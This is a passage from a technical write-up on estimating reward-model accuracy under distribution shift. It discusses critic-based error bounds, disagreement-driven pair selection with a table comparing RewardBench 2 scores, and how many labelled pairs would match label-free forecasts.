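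The tighter version of the bound wouldn't work for reward models, though, because a linear critic given only each response's score can either keep the model's ranking or reverse it. It therefore disagrees with the model on none of the pairs or all of them in both datasets, so its discrepancy is always zero. The critic needs the full features, and the version of the bound that uses them was on average 28 points below the true accuracy for images. For a reward model that is 70% accurate, a bound that loose would guarantee only 42%.

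The sampling term is also large. With HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs as the source and δ = 1%, it adds 10 points even with unlimited target text. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 23,000 held-out source pairs, more than half of HelpSteer3.

The Llama model that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 has a source error of 20.7% and loses 18.4 points on Anthropic's helpful pairs. For this model, the critic's discrepancy must be at least 18.4 points for the assumption to hold and below 19.3 points for the bound to beat guessing, a range of less than one point.

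Labelling shift creates a further problem. Mishra and Liu show that λ then returns to the bound, and the critic can't estimate it.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, use disagreement between reward models to decide which pairs to label. They took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, rewrote them to be harder and more varied, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They then scored every response with ten reward models and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.

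For two reward models R and Q, the method selects the responses A and B with the largest value of

|[R(A) − R(B)] − [Q(A) − Q(B)]|

The disagreement between two models is large when one strongly prefers response A and the other strongly prefers response B. Ten response pairs were selected for each of the 45 possible match-ups between models, giving 450 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each pair, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a ranking.

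The ranking differs sharply from that of RewardBench 2. The table shows the four reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores appeared earlier.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge on selected pairs | Rank among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% | 10 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 37.6% | 7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% | 4 |
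| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of results is −0.8, but four models are too few to show a general reversal. An older Skywork model built on Gemma 2 27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs.

The agreement rates cover only the pairs on which two models disagreed most, so they don't estimate ordinary accuracy. In each disagreement one model is right and the other wrong, so the rates for all ten models average almost exactly 50%. A model with a rate of 24.9% was wrong in about three-quarters of its most extreme disagreements, but it could still be right about most pairs.

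The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the reversal. On 200 of the selected pairs, three AI judges each agreed with the majority of three human researchers at least 92.5% of the time. Rankings were also stable across five runs with different prompts and response writers.

The rescaling could matter more. One extreme score can squeeze a model's other scores into a narrow range, and the selection then depends mostly on its opponent's strong preferences. Stretching a model's scores without changing their order would not affect its pairwise accuracy but could change which pairs are selected. Luo and colleagues suggest that static benchmarks overestimate the last-placed model, but it may have placed last partly because of the shape of its score distribution.

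### How many labels would do as well?

If a reward model's accuracy is near 70%, an estimate from 400 randomly sampled, labelled target pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points, and one from 2,000 pairs has a margin of about 2 points. With 400 pairs, the estimate is off by about 1.8 points on average. We can convert the average error of each label-free forecast into the number of labelled pairs that would give the same average error.

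| Forecast and test | Average error | Labelled pairs with the same average error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement line, satellite images | 1.3 points | 790 |
| Confidence threshold, Amazon reviews | 1.6 points | 520 |
| Agreement line, tumour images | 5.5 points | 45 |
| Confidence threshold, online comments | 7.1 points | 26 |
| Confidence threshold, hardest set of new objects | 18.3 points | 4 |

The conversion is rough because the original tasks had different accuracies and numbers of classes. Still, a label-free forecast can be as accurate as an estimate from several hundred labels or from only a handful, and developers often won't know in advance which to expect.

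Labels also give safer lower limits on accuracy than the critic does. With about 50 labelled pairs, the 99% lower limit is typically 15 points below the true accuracy, which is as loose as the critic's bound with outputs. About 15 pairs give a limit as loose as the critic's bound with features. Neither label-based limit assumes anything about the labelling rule, but the pairs must be a random sample of the target dataset, labelled by its own annotators. An AI judge could label pairs more cheaply, but the result would measure agreement with the judge's preferences.

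Errors of several points matter because the gaps are small. Le and colleagues measured a mean target gap of 5.2 points. Forecasting 5.2 points for all 24 of their transfers would give an average error of 4.9 points, so a label-free method with an error of 7 points would be worse than this constant forecast.

Measuring a gap takes more labels than measuring one model's accuracy, because it also requires a model trained on the target. Suppose a developer has such a model and it disagrees with the source-trained model on 25% of target pairs. Detecting a true gap of 5.2 points with 80% probability would then take a random sample of about 720 pairs. Pairs on which the models agree don't affect the gap, because both models are right or both are wrong. The developer therefore has to label only the roughly 180 pairs on which the models disagree, but has to label all of them, not just the most extreme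 ones that Luo and colleagues' method would select.
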